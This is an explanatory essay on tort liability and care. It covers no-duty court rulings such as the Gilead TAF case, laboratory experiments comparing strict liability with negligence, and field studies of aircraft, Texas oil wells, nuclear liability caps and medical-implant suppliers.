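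If the digger had to pay the café $400, he would be willing to spend up to $400 to prevent a net loss of $60 to the two businesses and their customers. Under strict liability, he would also dig too little, because he would pay almost seven times that loss for each accident. With no duty to the café, he pays $60 too little instead of $340 too much. He must still pay the electricity company for the cable, which gives him a reason to check for cables before he digs.

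A duty rule cannot produce the ideal payment of $60. H2O's *Duty*, a casebook chapter on emotional and economic harm, describes duty as "an on/off gate". People who are owed a duty can claim their whole loss, and everyone else gets nothing. To calculate the net loss in each case, a court would have to find every competitor who gained, and courts do not make those competitors pay the money back.

The transfer argument also fails when competitors have no spare capacity. During the 1977 blackout, the café across the street would have been dark too, so lost sales were mostly a real loss. The delay in *Robins* came during the First World War, when ships were scarce. If every other ship was busy, leaving a steamship idle for two weeks meant some cargo did not move. The argument is strongest for small accidents, such as a single cut cable, and weakest for failures that hit a whole city or industry.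 But judges also worry most about unlimited liability in those large failures.

### Gun makers and the people shot

In the hydrant and blackout cases, the defendant had failed to provide a service, whereas gun makers supply the weapon that causes the injury, although someone else fires it. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in federal court, arguing that careless marketing and distribution had fed an illegal market. Another plaintiff, Steven Fox, had survived being shot by a friend, and the gun, which the friend had bought from the trunk of a car, was never found.

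The jury found 15 manufacturers negligent and awarded Fox and his mother a total of $4 million against three of them. Each was to pay in proportion to its share of the national handgun market, so Beretta, with 6.03%, was to pay about $241,000. On appeal, the federal judges asked the New York Court of Appeals whether state law recognized a duty in such a case, and the court answered that it did not.

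The New York judges again pointed to the number of possible plaintiffs, which could include anyone shot by a criminal. They also thought the link between manufacturers and shootings was too remote, since a gun usually passed through a wholesaler, a shop and at least one buyer before reaching the criminal. They did consider the scale of sales to some extent. The plaintiffs had not shown that particular dealers supplied a disproportionate share of illegal guns, so a duty would have covered far more sales than the dangerous ones. The judges left room for a claim against a manufacturer that kept supplying distributors it knew, or should have known, were regularly selling to traffickers.

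For shootings by criminals, the ruling reduced the protected share almost to zero. Buyers whose guns blew up in their hands could still sue, but their claims give a manufacturer no reason to watch where its guns go. Hay and Spier require the shooter's liability to fill this gap, but most criminals cannot pay damages. The model therefore predicts that damages will not make manufacturers take care over distribution, unless a case falls within the exception the judges left open. Licensing laws and reputation may still have some influence.

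Here, care and scale are hard to separate, because a manufacturer's main precaution would be to stop supplying some dealers or send them fewer guns. A rule that removes the reason for care therefore also removes a reason to sell less. Under the jury's method of dividing the award, a manufacturer found negligent would pay twice as much if it sold twice as many guns, so the award would work partly like a tax on sales. But halving its supply to traffickers would save it little unless its total sales also fell. The Court of Appeals also rejected market-share liability, partly because the manufacturers had contributed to the illegal market to different degrees.

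### A safer drug that came late

In a case about HIV drugs, the California Supreme Court directly considered how liability would affect the scale and direction of an industry's work. Gilead Sciences won approval in 2001 for its first drug based on a compound called TDF. The company was already working on a related compound, TAF, and tested it against TDF in a two-week trial with 30 patients. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its TDF patent expired.

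Patients who had taken TDF alleged that it had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They argued that Gilead knew by 2004 that TAF was safer, and delayed it to make as much money as possible from both drugs. They said TAF could have been on sale in 2006. Gilead replied that the trial had shown no meaningful improvement and that a better drug would have earned it another $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. Stempel reported for Reuters that about 24,000 patients had claims.

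The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, so they could not sue under ordinary product defect law. An appeals court let them sue for negligence anyway, but on August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court reversed by six votes to one and ordered judgment for Gilead. Writing for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) held that drug makers owe users of a nondefective drug no duty of care in deciding whether and when to bring a possibly safer alternative to market. Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules* reported that the ruling ended years of litigation.

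Some of the majority's reasons resemble those in the New York cases. The patients' injuries depended on events that Gilead did not control, including the results of larger trials, the regulator's decision and each doctor's choice of drug. Gilead told the court that fewer than one in eight medicines entering clinical trials are approved, and the patients did not dispute this.

Other reasons concern the amount and kind of research companies do. Groban thought a duty would push companies toward small improvements to existing drugs and away from diseases with no treatment, because they could be sued only for neglecting an alternative. Companies might avoid early studies of backup drugs, since the results could later be used against them, or hold back a useful drug until they had tested every alternative. Groban also worried about other industries, such as carmakers, which could face claims for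 not offering automatic braking sooner. AI companies could make much the same argument about innovation.

Unlike most people excluded by no-duty rules, the patients were the company's own customers. Groban thought the market already gave them some protection, since drug makers gain market share and protect their reputations by selling safer products. Justice Kelli Evans, the only dissenter in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, replied that patents remove that competition. Patients who needed tenofovir to stay alive could buy it only from Gilead, and a company with a monopoly on the old drug may gain by delaying the new one. On this point the dissent fits the model better, because buyers who can't switch to another seller can't punish a company for being slow.

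Evans also challenged the predictions about research. She cited a 2013 study from RAND, a research institute, which found evidence that drug litigation had both large benefits and large costs but could not compare them quantitatively. According to the study, liability was unlikely to change many decisions about drugs with small markets, since companies often lacked a financial reason to develop them anyway. In a 2017 case about warning labels, the same court had rejected a drug company's claim that liability would stifle innovation, partly for lack of evidence. Groban answered that keeping a label accurate costs far less than running years of clinical trials.

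A rough version of the Hand test shows why the merits were hard to judge. Gilead had estimated that finishing the trials and winning approval would cost about $100 million, or about $4,200 for each of the 24,000 patients. Even if TAF had only a one-in-eight chance of approval, finishing the work would have been worthwhile if approval spared patients an average of about $33,000 of harm each. Serious kidney damage could easily cost more than that, but some patients would not have switched drugs or would have been injured anyway, and nobody in 2004 knew how many people would be hurt. In the patients' favor, TAF had already passed an early trial, and Gilead eventually spent the money, so the real cost was that of spending it sooner. Evans thought a jury could weigh such facts, but Groban thought that jurors looking back would too often condemn decisions that had been reasonable at the time.

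Under the ruling, Gilead must still design its drugs carefully and warn of their dangers, so the model does not predict that TDF itself would become less safe. It predicts that damages will no longer influence when a company releases a safer substitute.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Much of Groban's reasoning relies on the idea that a company cannot know a drug is safer before large trials, but the holding is not expressly limited to that period. Evans read it as protecting companies even after those trials have shown which drug is better. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero went further than the majority, arguing that manufacturers in every industry owe users no duty beyond selling products without defects, so drug companies needed no special exception.

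### Predictions without follow-up

These opinions are good evidence of what judges feared, but not of whether those fears were justified. Kaye did not require Con Edison to prove that the claims would be crushing. Several of Groban's predictions came from arguments that industry groups and other outsiders submitted to the court. Evans wrote that drug makers had in theory always owed this duty and that drug development had not stopped. But no court had ever held a company liable for such a delay, so the companies may not have taken the duty into account.

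Reported cases are also an unusual sample. Hylton points out that disputes in which a no-duty rule looks harsh are the most likely to reach court. The law reports include a famous opinion about a warehouse that burned beside a dry hydrant, but not the fires that crews put out in time. Someone who reads only the opinions could think the rule more damaging than it is, but could equally miss small lapses in care that never led to a lawsuit.

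The judges ruled before they could see how the companies would respond, so the opinions contain no figures on water pressure in Rensselaer after 1928, Con Edison's spending on reliability after 1985, or the number of dealers that gun makers dropped after 2001. Researchers could measure some of these effects by comparing states. In 1964, Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a claim against a water company over failed hydrants, while New York kept the no-duty rule from *Moch*. If that rule weakens care, private water companies' hydrants should fail more often in New York than in similar Pennsylvania towns.

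## Laboratory experiments on liability rules

Judges have to guess how a company will respond to a duty, because outsiders can rarely see what it spends on care. In a laboratory, researchers can record every precaution that participants pay for and change the liability rule while keeping everything else the same. But these experiments are less realistic, since most participants are students playing for a few euros.

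### Strict liability and negligence compared

Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990) reported the first laboratory experiment on liability rules. Participants decided how much to spend on preventing an accident, knowing which rule would decide whether they paid for the harm. The basic economic model predicts equal care under strict liability and under negligence with an efficient standard. McAdams's *Experimental Law and Economics* (1998) reports that participants under strict liability spent too much at first and too little later, while those under negligence stayed closer to the efficient level. One likely reason is that a negligence standard gives people a target, whereas under strict liability they must work out how much to spend.

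McAdams also describes the pair's 1992 study of accidents that both parties could help prevent. Its results mostly matched the theory, but negligence worked better when careless victims lost their right to compensation, although this defense makes no difference to negligence in the basic model.

The accidents in the 1990 experiment had no real victims, and every participant faced some form of liability. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, added a real victim and a condition without liability. They recruited 192 undergraduates at the University of Jena in Germany, and the 180 who did best at a set of sums went on to the main task. Each played an injurer with 40 tokens, at six tokens to the euro. In each of five rounds there was a 5% chance of an accident, in which another participant would lose all her tokens, either 30 or 50. The injurer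 could pay one token to cut that chance to 1%. Paying always made the two better off on average, because it reduced expected harm by 1.2 or 2 tokens. Participants then played the five rounds again.

A purely self-interested participant would pay for care in every round under either liability rule. On average, participants paid 66% of the time under strict liability and 70% under negligence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike Kornhauser and Schotter, Angelova and colleagues offered only a choice between care and no care, which may have made strict liability easier to deal with.

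They also found that it made no significant difference whether the injurer could afford to compensate the victim in full. This is weaker evidence against the judgment-proof problem than it seems, because even injurers who could not pay the full 50 tokens had at least 35 to lose. One token of care still saved them at least 1.4 in expected damages, and the model predicted that they would pay for that care. In *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert found that insolvency did lead to too little investment in safety when two firms with limited assets jointly caused harm.

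### Care when nobody is liable

The condition without liability is the closest laboratory match to a no-duty rule that excludes every victim. The Jena students paid for care 50% of the time in this condition, although the model predicts no care. But 27% of participants without liability never or almost never paid, compared with 8% under strict liability and 10% under negligence.

Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, ran an experiment in Bonn with 308 participants, about 97% of them students. Half were injurers and half were victims. Each injurer had 750 points, worth two cents each, and chose how many to spend on care, up to 240. An accident was certain if he spent nothing, 60% likely if he spent 60 points, and 20% likely if he spent 240. In an accident the victim lost 300 points, and a liable injurer had to repay 270 of them regardless of how much he had spent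 on care.

Spending 60 points on care was best for the pair, while a self-interested injurer would have spent 45 with liability and nothing without it. Injurers spent more than that in both cases, averaging 125 points when they owed damages and 49 when they owed nothing. Liability therefore raised care by about 150%.

Injurers without liability spent an average of 49 points on care, close to the ideal of 60, but 34% of them spent nothing, compared with 8% of those who owed damages. The cost of care plus the expected harm is 240 points for an injurer who spends 60, 249 for one who spends 120, and 300 for one who spends nothing. The extra caution under liability therefore added little to the total, while participants who took no care caused most of the loss.

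Each injurer made a second choice under a different rule, with a new victim. When there was no liability, people who had first faced damages or a fine did not take significantly more or less care than people who had started without liability. A habit of care formed only minutes earlier therefore did not clearly persist once the damages or fine no longer applied.

Under the fine, injurers paid the same 270 points as under damages, but the money went to a charity and the victim got nothing. Injurers then spent 99 points on care, significantly less than under damages. When the researchers instead shared the fines among all participants, injurers took no less care than under damages. Who receives the money can therefore affect how much care injurers take, which complicates proposals to make them pay the state.

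A no-duty rule also relies on victims to protect themselves. Guerra and Parisi (2022), in *Injurers versus Victims*, tested the model's assumption that people who face uncompensated harm behave like people who face liability for the same risk. They found qualified support for it.

### Choosing whether to act at all

In all these experiments, participants could choose how careful to be but not how much risky activity to carry out. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, came closer to offering a choice of activity level. Their 196 participants, in Québec and Strasbourg, played 20 rounds in changing groups of four. In each round a participant chose between a harmless action that earned 6 tokens and a harmful one that earned more but took 4 tokens from each of the other three. The harmful action earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 tokens, drawn at random, and only the participant knew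 the amount.

The harmful action caused 12 tokens of harm, so it was worth taking for the group only when it earned 20 or 22 tokens. Participants could decide whether to take the action but had no way to make it safer.

Without liability, participants took the harmful action 88% of the time when it earned 14 and 97% when it earned 16. When strict liability always applied, they took it 10% and 18% of the time. Under a negligence rule that required compensation only in these two wasteful cases, they took it 15% of the time in both. Across all rounds, harmful actions made up 96% of choices without liability, 50% under strict liability and 55% under negligence, and the best share was about half. A group that always chose the harmful action would earn no more on average than one that never did, because the gains from the worthwhile harmful actions would only cancel the losses from the wasteful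 ones.

| Experiment | Measure | Best for the group | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | How often participants paid for care | 100% | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Average points spent on care | 60 | 49 | 125 | – |
| Deffains and colleagues | How often participants took the harmful action when it earned 14 or 16 | 0% | 88% and 97% | 10% and 18% | 15% and 15% |

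*Laws and Norms* tested a negligence rule that made participants pay whenever an action did more harm than good, as if a judge had weighed the value of the activity against its danger. Courts do not usually apply negligence this way. The experiment gave participants no precautions to take, so an ordinary court would never have found anyone negligent, and participants would have faced the same payoffs as they did without liability. The experiment is good evidence that damages can restrain an activity when they depend on the activity itself, but it did not test whether ordinary negligence leaves activity unrestrained.

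Strict liability also discouraged some actions that benefited the group. When the harmful action earned 20 tokens, participants who always had to compensate took it 83% of the time, compared with 94% under negligence. Both figures should have been 100%, since a participant who earned 20 tokens and paid 12 in compensation kept 8, two more than the harmless action earned.

Jurors in negligence cases may unintentionally hold a firm's scale against it. *The Denominator Blindness Effect* (*American Law and Economics Review*) describes an experiment in which 422 adults eligible for jury service considered the number of accidents when judging risks but seemed to ignore exposure, such as the size of a company's operations. If one drone firm flies ten times as much as another and is equally careful, such jurors might think it more reckless because it has had more accidents. A firm that expected this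 would have some reason to stay small, unless a no-duty rule kept the case from the jury.

### When damages cover only part of the harm

Deffains and colleagues also ran both rules with a 50% chance that a liable participant would have to pay. The expected payment is the same as with a protected share of one half. A self-interested participant would always have chosen the harmful action, because it earned at least 8 tokens more than the harmless one and expected damages were only 6.

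Participants held back more than that. Under strict liability, they took the harmful action 42% of the time when it earned 14 and 64% when it earned 16. Under negligence, they took it 54% and 75% of the time. According to Deffains and colleagues, Eisenberg and Engel found in 2014 that damages too unlikely to deter a self-interested person still improved contributions to a common fund.

The researchers explain the result by estimating how much weight participants gave to other people's uncompensated losses. Without liability, participants treated each token others lost as a loss of 0.28 tokens to themselves. The weight was 0.37 under negligence and 0.50 under strict liability, although the gap between those two rules was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for individual differences. With a weight of 0.50 and half-enforced strict liability, a participant who could earn 14 tokens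 would gain 2 after expected damages but would count the others' expected loss of 6 as 3, so she would hold back. If she could earn 16, she would gain 4 and go ahead. Actual choices were noisier but moved in the same direction.

Excluding half the victims might therefore do less damage than financial incentives alone would suggest. But a random chance of escaping payment applies equally to all victims, whereas under a no-duty rule the injurer knows in advance whose losses they won't have to pay for. If liability makes people care more about the victims it protects, that effect may not extend to the ones it leaves out.

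### Conscience, blame and expectations

Several findings suggest that concern for others explains most of the care people take without liability. In Jena, participants who described themselves as more selfish paid for care less often when nobody was liable, but not when they faced liability, so liability seems to have worked mainly by changing the behavior of more selfish participants. In Bonn, injurers who gave up more money to benefit another person in a separate task also took more care when they were not liable.

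People's beliefs about what others expect may also affect how much care they take. In Bonn, injurers who believed that their victims expected a lot of care took more of it. They reported these beliefs only after choosing how much care to take, so some may have been justifying their choices. In a separate survey of 84 people, views about how much care was socially appropriate were fairly similar whether or not the injurer was liable. This suggests that a norm of care can exist without a legal duty.

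A norm did not always prevent harm, however. In *Laws and Norms*, almost everyone took the harmful action when there was no liability, even though participants could send each other disapproval points. They received an average of eight points per round without liability, and people who received points after a harmful action were less likely to repeat it. Holding back cost 8 or 10 tokens a round, compared with one token for care in Jena, and participants could expect the rest of their group to harm them too. These differences may explain why conscience had so much less effect, but no experiment varied them one at a time.

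Eisenberg and Engel (2016) tried to separate these influences in *Unpacking Negligence Liability*. According to Deffains and colleagues' summary of the results, a negligence rule reminds people of norms, exposes them to formal blame and threatens them with damages, and each of these increases care. A no-duty rule removes the damages and the formal finding of fault, leaving only whatever norms people already hold.

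### From students to companies

Companies have weaker reasons than the students in the Jena experiment to be careful for a stranger's sake. A token of care cost the students about 17 cents, and they had no competitors who could take their customers by not paying it. A company's managers may want to be careful, but they are spending the owners' money and may lose sales to cheaper rivals. The students also chose before they knew whether they would be injurer or victim, which may have made it easier to imagine the victim's position.

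The weight of 0.28 gives a rough idea of how much concern for others might reduce harm without a duty. Someone who gave that weight to strangers' losses would pay for a precaution only if it prevented harm of at least 3.6 times its cost. Maintenance in the drone example prevents harm of only twice its cost, so an owner with that much concern would skip it if the firm owed no duty. He would count each unit's harm of 10 as 2.8 and fly about 17 units instead of 20. Total harm would fall from 200 to about 172, still far above the 68 under negligence. Concern for others would slightly reduce activity and preserve precautions that are very cheap relative to the harm they prevent, but it would not replace the duty.

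Other pressures on companies work in the opposite direction. A company may fear bad publicity, regulators or objections from its staff, whereas the injurers in Jena and Bonn were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. These experiments leave out both competition and reputation, so they cannot show which matters more. Students may also respond differently from other people. McAdams cites a study in which students reacted more than prisoners to harsher punishment, while prisoners reacted more to the certainty of punishment.

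The experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. In all three that included a condition without liability, people took less care or did more harm when they were not liable, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the task.

None of these experiments lets participants choose both how carefully and how often to act, although Angelova and colleagues proposed such a test. Nor does any let some victims claim while excluding others. A test of partial exclusion could use the Bonn payoffs. Suppose each injurer endangered four people who would each lose 75 points, and those allowed to claim could recover 90% of their loss. A self-interested injurer would spend 45 points on care if all four could claim, 15 if only two could, and nothing if only one could. Spending on care above those amounts would measure how much concern for others remains when the law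 excludes some victims.

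## Field evidence from industries whose liability changed

Legislatures sometimes change a whole industry's liability on a known date, which lets economists compare what people did before and after. The pilots, drillers and manufacturers in these studies faced competition, insurance bills and the risk of bankruptcy, which the laboratory experiments left out. But prices, technology and regulation also changed during the same years, so several of the researchers use difference-in-differences, in which they measure the change among people the law affected and subtract the change over the same period among similar people it did not affect.

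### Private aircraft after 1994

American makers of small aircraft could once be sued over any airplane they had ever built, and thousands of airplanes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Annual sales of general aviation aircraft, which are civil aircraft outside the airlines, fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred claims against manufacturers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. The Act immediately ended manufacturers' liability for about two thirds of the fleet.

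Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008) tested how the act affected accidents. It followed 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry from 1982 to 2003, for a total of 367,176 yearly records. It compared aircraft over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the act, controlling for model, year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of age. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The fall was almost the same among aircraft that turned 18 after the act passed, and a placebo test that dated the act to 1987 found no fall. Tabarrok's 2013 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, puts the fall in the published article at 13.6%.

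Ending liability could not lead the manufacturer to make these aircraft less safe, because it had designed and built them at least 18 years earlier, but it did change the owner's incentives. Suppose a crash would cost an owner $100,000, and he expects to recover $40,000 from the manufacturer if he can sue. An extra inspection that cuts the chance of a crash by one percentage point is worth $600 to him while he can sue and $1,000 when he can't. If it costs $800, he will pay for it only after he has lost the right to sue. He also has a reason to fly less, because he would bear more of the loss from a crash.

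Owners seem to have both flown less and taken more care. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67%, though from a small base. Total hours flown also fell, but the data were too coarse for Helland and Tabarrok to rule out chance. To measure precautions, they used accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, since careful and careless pilots should be about equally likely to have one. After the act, the crews of older aircraft in these accidents were more likely to be wearing seat belts and to have filed a flight plan. The aircraft were about 14.5% more likely to have had an inspection in the past year.

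The evidence is less clear on which accidents the act prevented. In the 2008 paper, only minor accidents fell. They made up 12% of all accidents, so the estimate implied that they had almost disappeared, an effect Helland and Tabarrok thought too large. The published article reports that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell. The 2008 paper estimates that the act saved about 58 lives a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell by the same proportion as other accidents.

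The result does not carry over to strangers. A person living under a flight path cannot inspect the aircraft or keep it on the ground at night. If she lost her right to sue, the people who could protect her would have less reason to do so, and she could do almost nothing to make up for it. The act preserved claims by people who were not aboard the aircraft. Pilots also had a say in the act, and their associations lobbied hard for it because they wanted manufacturers back in business. Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalizing even to other customers, because regulators supervise aviation closely and pilots can get a great deal of safety information.

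Their study holds the design of the aircraft fixed, so it cannot show whether manufacturers became less careful with new models. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews 2008) covers the years when liability was growing. Manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this rise. Owners kept flying old planes instead, and the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which have even more accidents. The size of this effect depends on how much of the fall in sales was caused by liability, which is hard to establish from a single industry in decline. But if liability caused even part of the fall, then reducing the scale of production through liability can lead to more deaths, because people keep using a more dangerous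 product when a safer replacement is too expensive.

### Texas drillers and their bonds

Oil and gas companies in Texas must plug a well when it stops producing, because an open well can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Many small companies were judgment-proof, so they could go bankrupt and leave their unplugged wells, known as orphan wells, to the state. In 2001, the legislature made liability harder to escape by requiring every operator to post a bond or similar guarantee, so that somebody else would pay if the operator did not. The rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each company from its next annual license renewal.

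*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studied the change using state records on more than 10,000 operators. The regulator assigned the renewal months, and companies that renewed early were much like those that renewed late. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already had bonds with the output of those that did not yet need them, in any month of the first year.

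Many small operators quit when the rule took effect. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* gives an exit rate of 14.9% that year, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of companies and barely changed among the largest fifth.

The rule had a much smaller effect on output. The smallest 80% of companies cut production by about 5% when they became subject to the rule, and no comparable drop followed license renewals in the surrounding years. Most of the oil that small companies gave up went to larger ones. About 13% of smaller companies' better leases changed hands in the first year of the rule, compared with about 4% in a normal year. The production that disappeared was mainly high-cost, and some of it may have been worth less than the harm it did.

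Harm fell by much more. Departing small companies had been leaving about 0.09 orphan wells per lease they had operated, and this rate fell by two thirds. Small companies' violations of water-protection rules fell by about a third per lease. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

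The blowout figure is the least reliable. Half of the blowout records lacked a permit number, so Boomhower could not reliably link accidents to companies and had to use statewide totals. The estimated fall in blowouts shrinks to 51% when he subtracts the change in neighboring Louisiana. He also measures the change in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Companies may have prepared early, but anything else that changed in Texas that summer could also have contributed. He checked the regulator's other new rules from those two years and found them mostly procedural. The Louisiana comparison gives similar results for exit and orphan wells but is too imprecise to determine the effect on output.

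Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, but warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the bond rule and about three a month after it. At his figure, that drop avoids roughly $19 million in damage a year, although part of the drop arose because fewer companies were leaving by then. The rule probably also drove out some operators who were worth keeping, because guarantors charge for assessing each driller as well as for the expected loss.

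The bonds did not end the problem. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that the money set aside is still too little to plug the state's thousands of low-producing wells, which eventually become the responsibility of the state or landowners. Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells tended to go to smaller companies. NBER's digest of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that non-producing wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that were sold produced about as much afterward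 as wells that kept the same operator. The pattern is consistent with owners passing their liabilities to companies that cannot pay them, though buyers may simply have received worse wells.

### The cap on nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear operators' liability began as a ten-year measure to protect a new industry. Congress has kept extending it, most recently to 2065, according to the energy blog MasterResource. As the economist Anthony Heyes explained in the policy magazine Regulation in 2002, operators then had to insure each reactor for $200 million. All operators shared any damage above that equally, up to about $88 million per reactor, so the whole industry could owe about $9.5 billion. Credible estimates of the damage from a severe accident ran into the hundreds of billions.

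The cap subsidizes nuclear power, because operators do not have to insure against the largest losses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted this in 1983, and so did the Department of Energy in 1992, but neither put a figure on it. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer one from the price of the insurance that operators did buy. Let q be the damage from accidents at one reactor in one year, in millions of dollars. They had two pieces of information about how likely each level of damage was:

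E[min(q, 160)] = 0.28

P(q > 10,000) = 0.0000008

The first line means that insurers, who covered the first $160 million of damage, expected to pay out about $280,000 a year. The second is the regulator's estimate of the chance of a disaster costing more than $10 billion. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve through these two points and used it to calculate the expected damage above the cap. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year when the cap was $560 million, and at $21 million after Congress raised the cap to $7 billion in 1988.

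Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found a mistake in how Dubin and Rothwell had used the first line of insurance. The insurer pays the first $160 million toward any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had counted only payments for accidents whose total damage stayed below that amount. To explain the same premium with fewer payments, they had to assume that accidents were more likely. The correction reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million before the increase in the cap and $2.3 million after it.

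Even the lower figures are doubtful. The second line gives accidents above $10 billion a chance of eight in ten million per reactor per year. If every one of them cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be only $80,000 a year. A subsidy of $2.3 million therefore depends on the fitted curve giving weight to accidents that cost trillions. Heyes later described both sets of estimates, including his own, as "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that the insurer knows the true odds of a disaster, and he doubted that anyone does. He thought the subsidy could be anywhere between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. His article also gives his own estimate as 2 or 3 cents, but at 2 cents a reactor that generates seven billion kilowatt-hours a year would gain $140 million, about sixty times the $2.3 million.

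Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, applied the same method to a Canadian plant under a cap of C$75 million. Across ten scenarios for the worst possible accident, the subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor per year. In every scenario, the operator bore less than a fifth of the expected damage. In the drone example, a firm in that position would skip maintenance. But a nuclear operator has other reasons to be careful, since regulators inspect its plant and a serious accident would destroy an expensive asset.

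These estimates measure the size of the subsidy, not what operators did with it. Most of the evidence on scale comes from the industry's own statements. In 1994, a vice-president of New Brunswick Power called the cap "a prerequisite" for the company's decision to build the Point Lepreau plant. The company was defending the cap at the time, but the claim is plausible because a utility has reason to avoid a plant that could bankrupt it.

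Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that sharing damages equally gives no operator a reason to consider the particular dangers of its own site. This is true of the shared layer, where an operator pays about 1% of the damage whether or not its own reactor failed, but the insurance each operator buys for itself can still reflect its plant's risk.

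An economist quoted by Econlib (2016) defends the cap by arguing that if neighbors expected full compensation, too many people and businesses would settle near reactors, and an accident would do more damage. Compensation does weaken victims' incentive to avoid harm, as in the model where pedestrians can walk less. But the cap targets this problem poorly, because it leaves compensation intact for small accidents, whose victims are mostly close neighbors, and reduces it for disasters that reach people who never chose to live near a reactor.

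### No-fault car insurance

Among everyday activities, economists have studied this question longest in driving. Under no-fault laws, which some American states adopted in the 1970s, a driver's own insurer pays for his minor injuries, and he can sue the other driver only for serious ones. Drivers therefore pay for less of the harm they do to others. In *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents* (1982), Elizabeth Landes associated these laws with more road deaths. David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss reached a similar result in 2001, but David Loughran found no clear effect in a RAND study published that year.

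States chose whether to adopt no-fault, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways that also affect road deaths. Deaths are also an indirect measure because families can still sue over them, so no-fault could weaken the care that prevents deaths only by making drivers less careful in general. A count of deaths also does not separate care from scale. If no-fault made insurance cheaper, people might drive more miles just as carefully, and deaths would rise.

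### Liability and new products

In the Gilead case, the judges disagreed about whether liability discourages research. The first large study of the question, by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), found that large American manufacturers that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also spent more on research relative to their size, the opposite of what the drug industry feared. Liability raises the cost of selling a new product, but it also gives companies a reason to invent safer ones. However, the study shows only a correlation in one period, and companies that develop unfamiliar products might need both more research and more insurance, whatever the law.

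In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found a case where liability did suppress innovation. Medical implants such as heart valves and pacemakers contain plastics that large chemical companies sell to many industries. In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Soon afterward, many plaintiffs also sued the suppliers of silicone for breast implants. Suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

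The suppliers' withdrawal makes sense even if implants are valuable. Suppose a chemical company earns $1 million a year from selling plastic to implant makers and expects lawsuits to cost it $3 million. It will stop selling, even if the implants are worth $100 million to patients, because almost none of that value reaches the supplier.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, and the gap grew as more suppliers left. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which sold into the same market but could more easily buy plastics abroad. This suggests that the decline was not simply due to the scandals frightening patients and doctors away from implants. The chemical companies' own patenting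 did not fall, since implants were a small part of their business.

Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without accounting for any injuries that liability prevented. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later. Galasso and Luo call their analysis of the recovery illustrative, because such a slow recovery could have other causes.

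This is the best field evidence for Hylton's argument that denying liability can enlarge a useful activity. The exemption was narrow, though, because implant makers, who controlled the design, still owed patients a duty. It would hurt patients most in a case like Vitek's, where the implant maker is bankrupt and only the supplier is left to sue.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits over medical devices more generally. Companies introduced fewer new products only in the categories where lawsuits occurred, and they did not patent less. The lawsuits also seem to have led them to develop safer devices. Together with the implant study, this suggests that liability harms innovation most when it falls on a supplier with little to gain from the product and little control over its safety.

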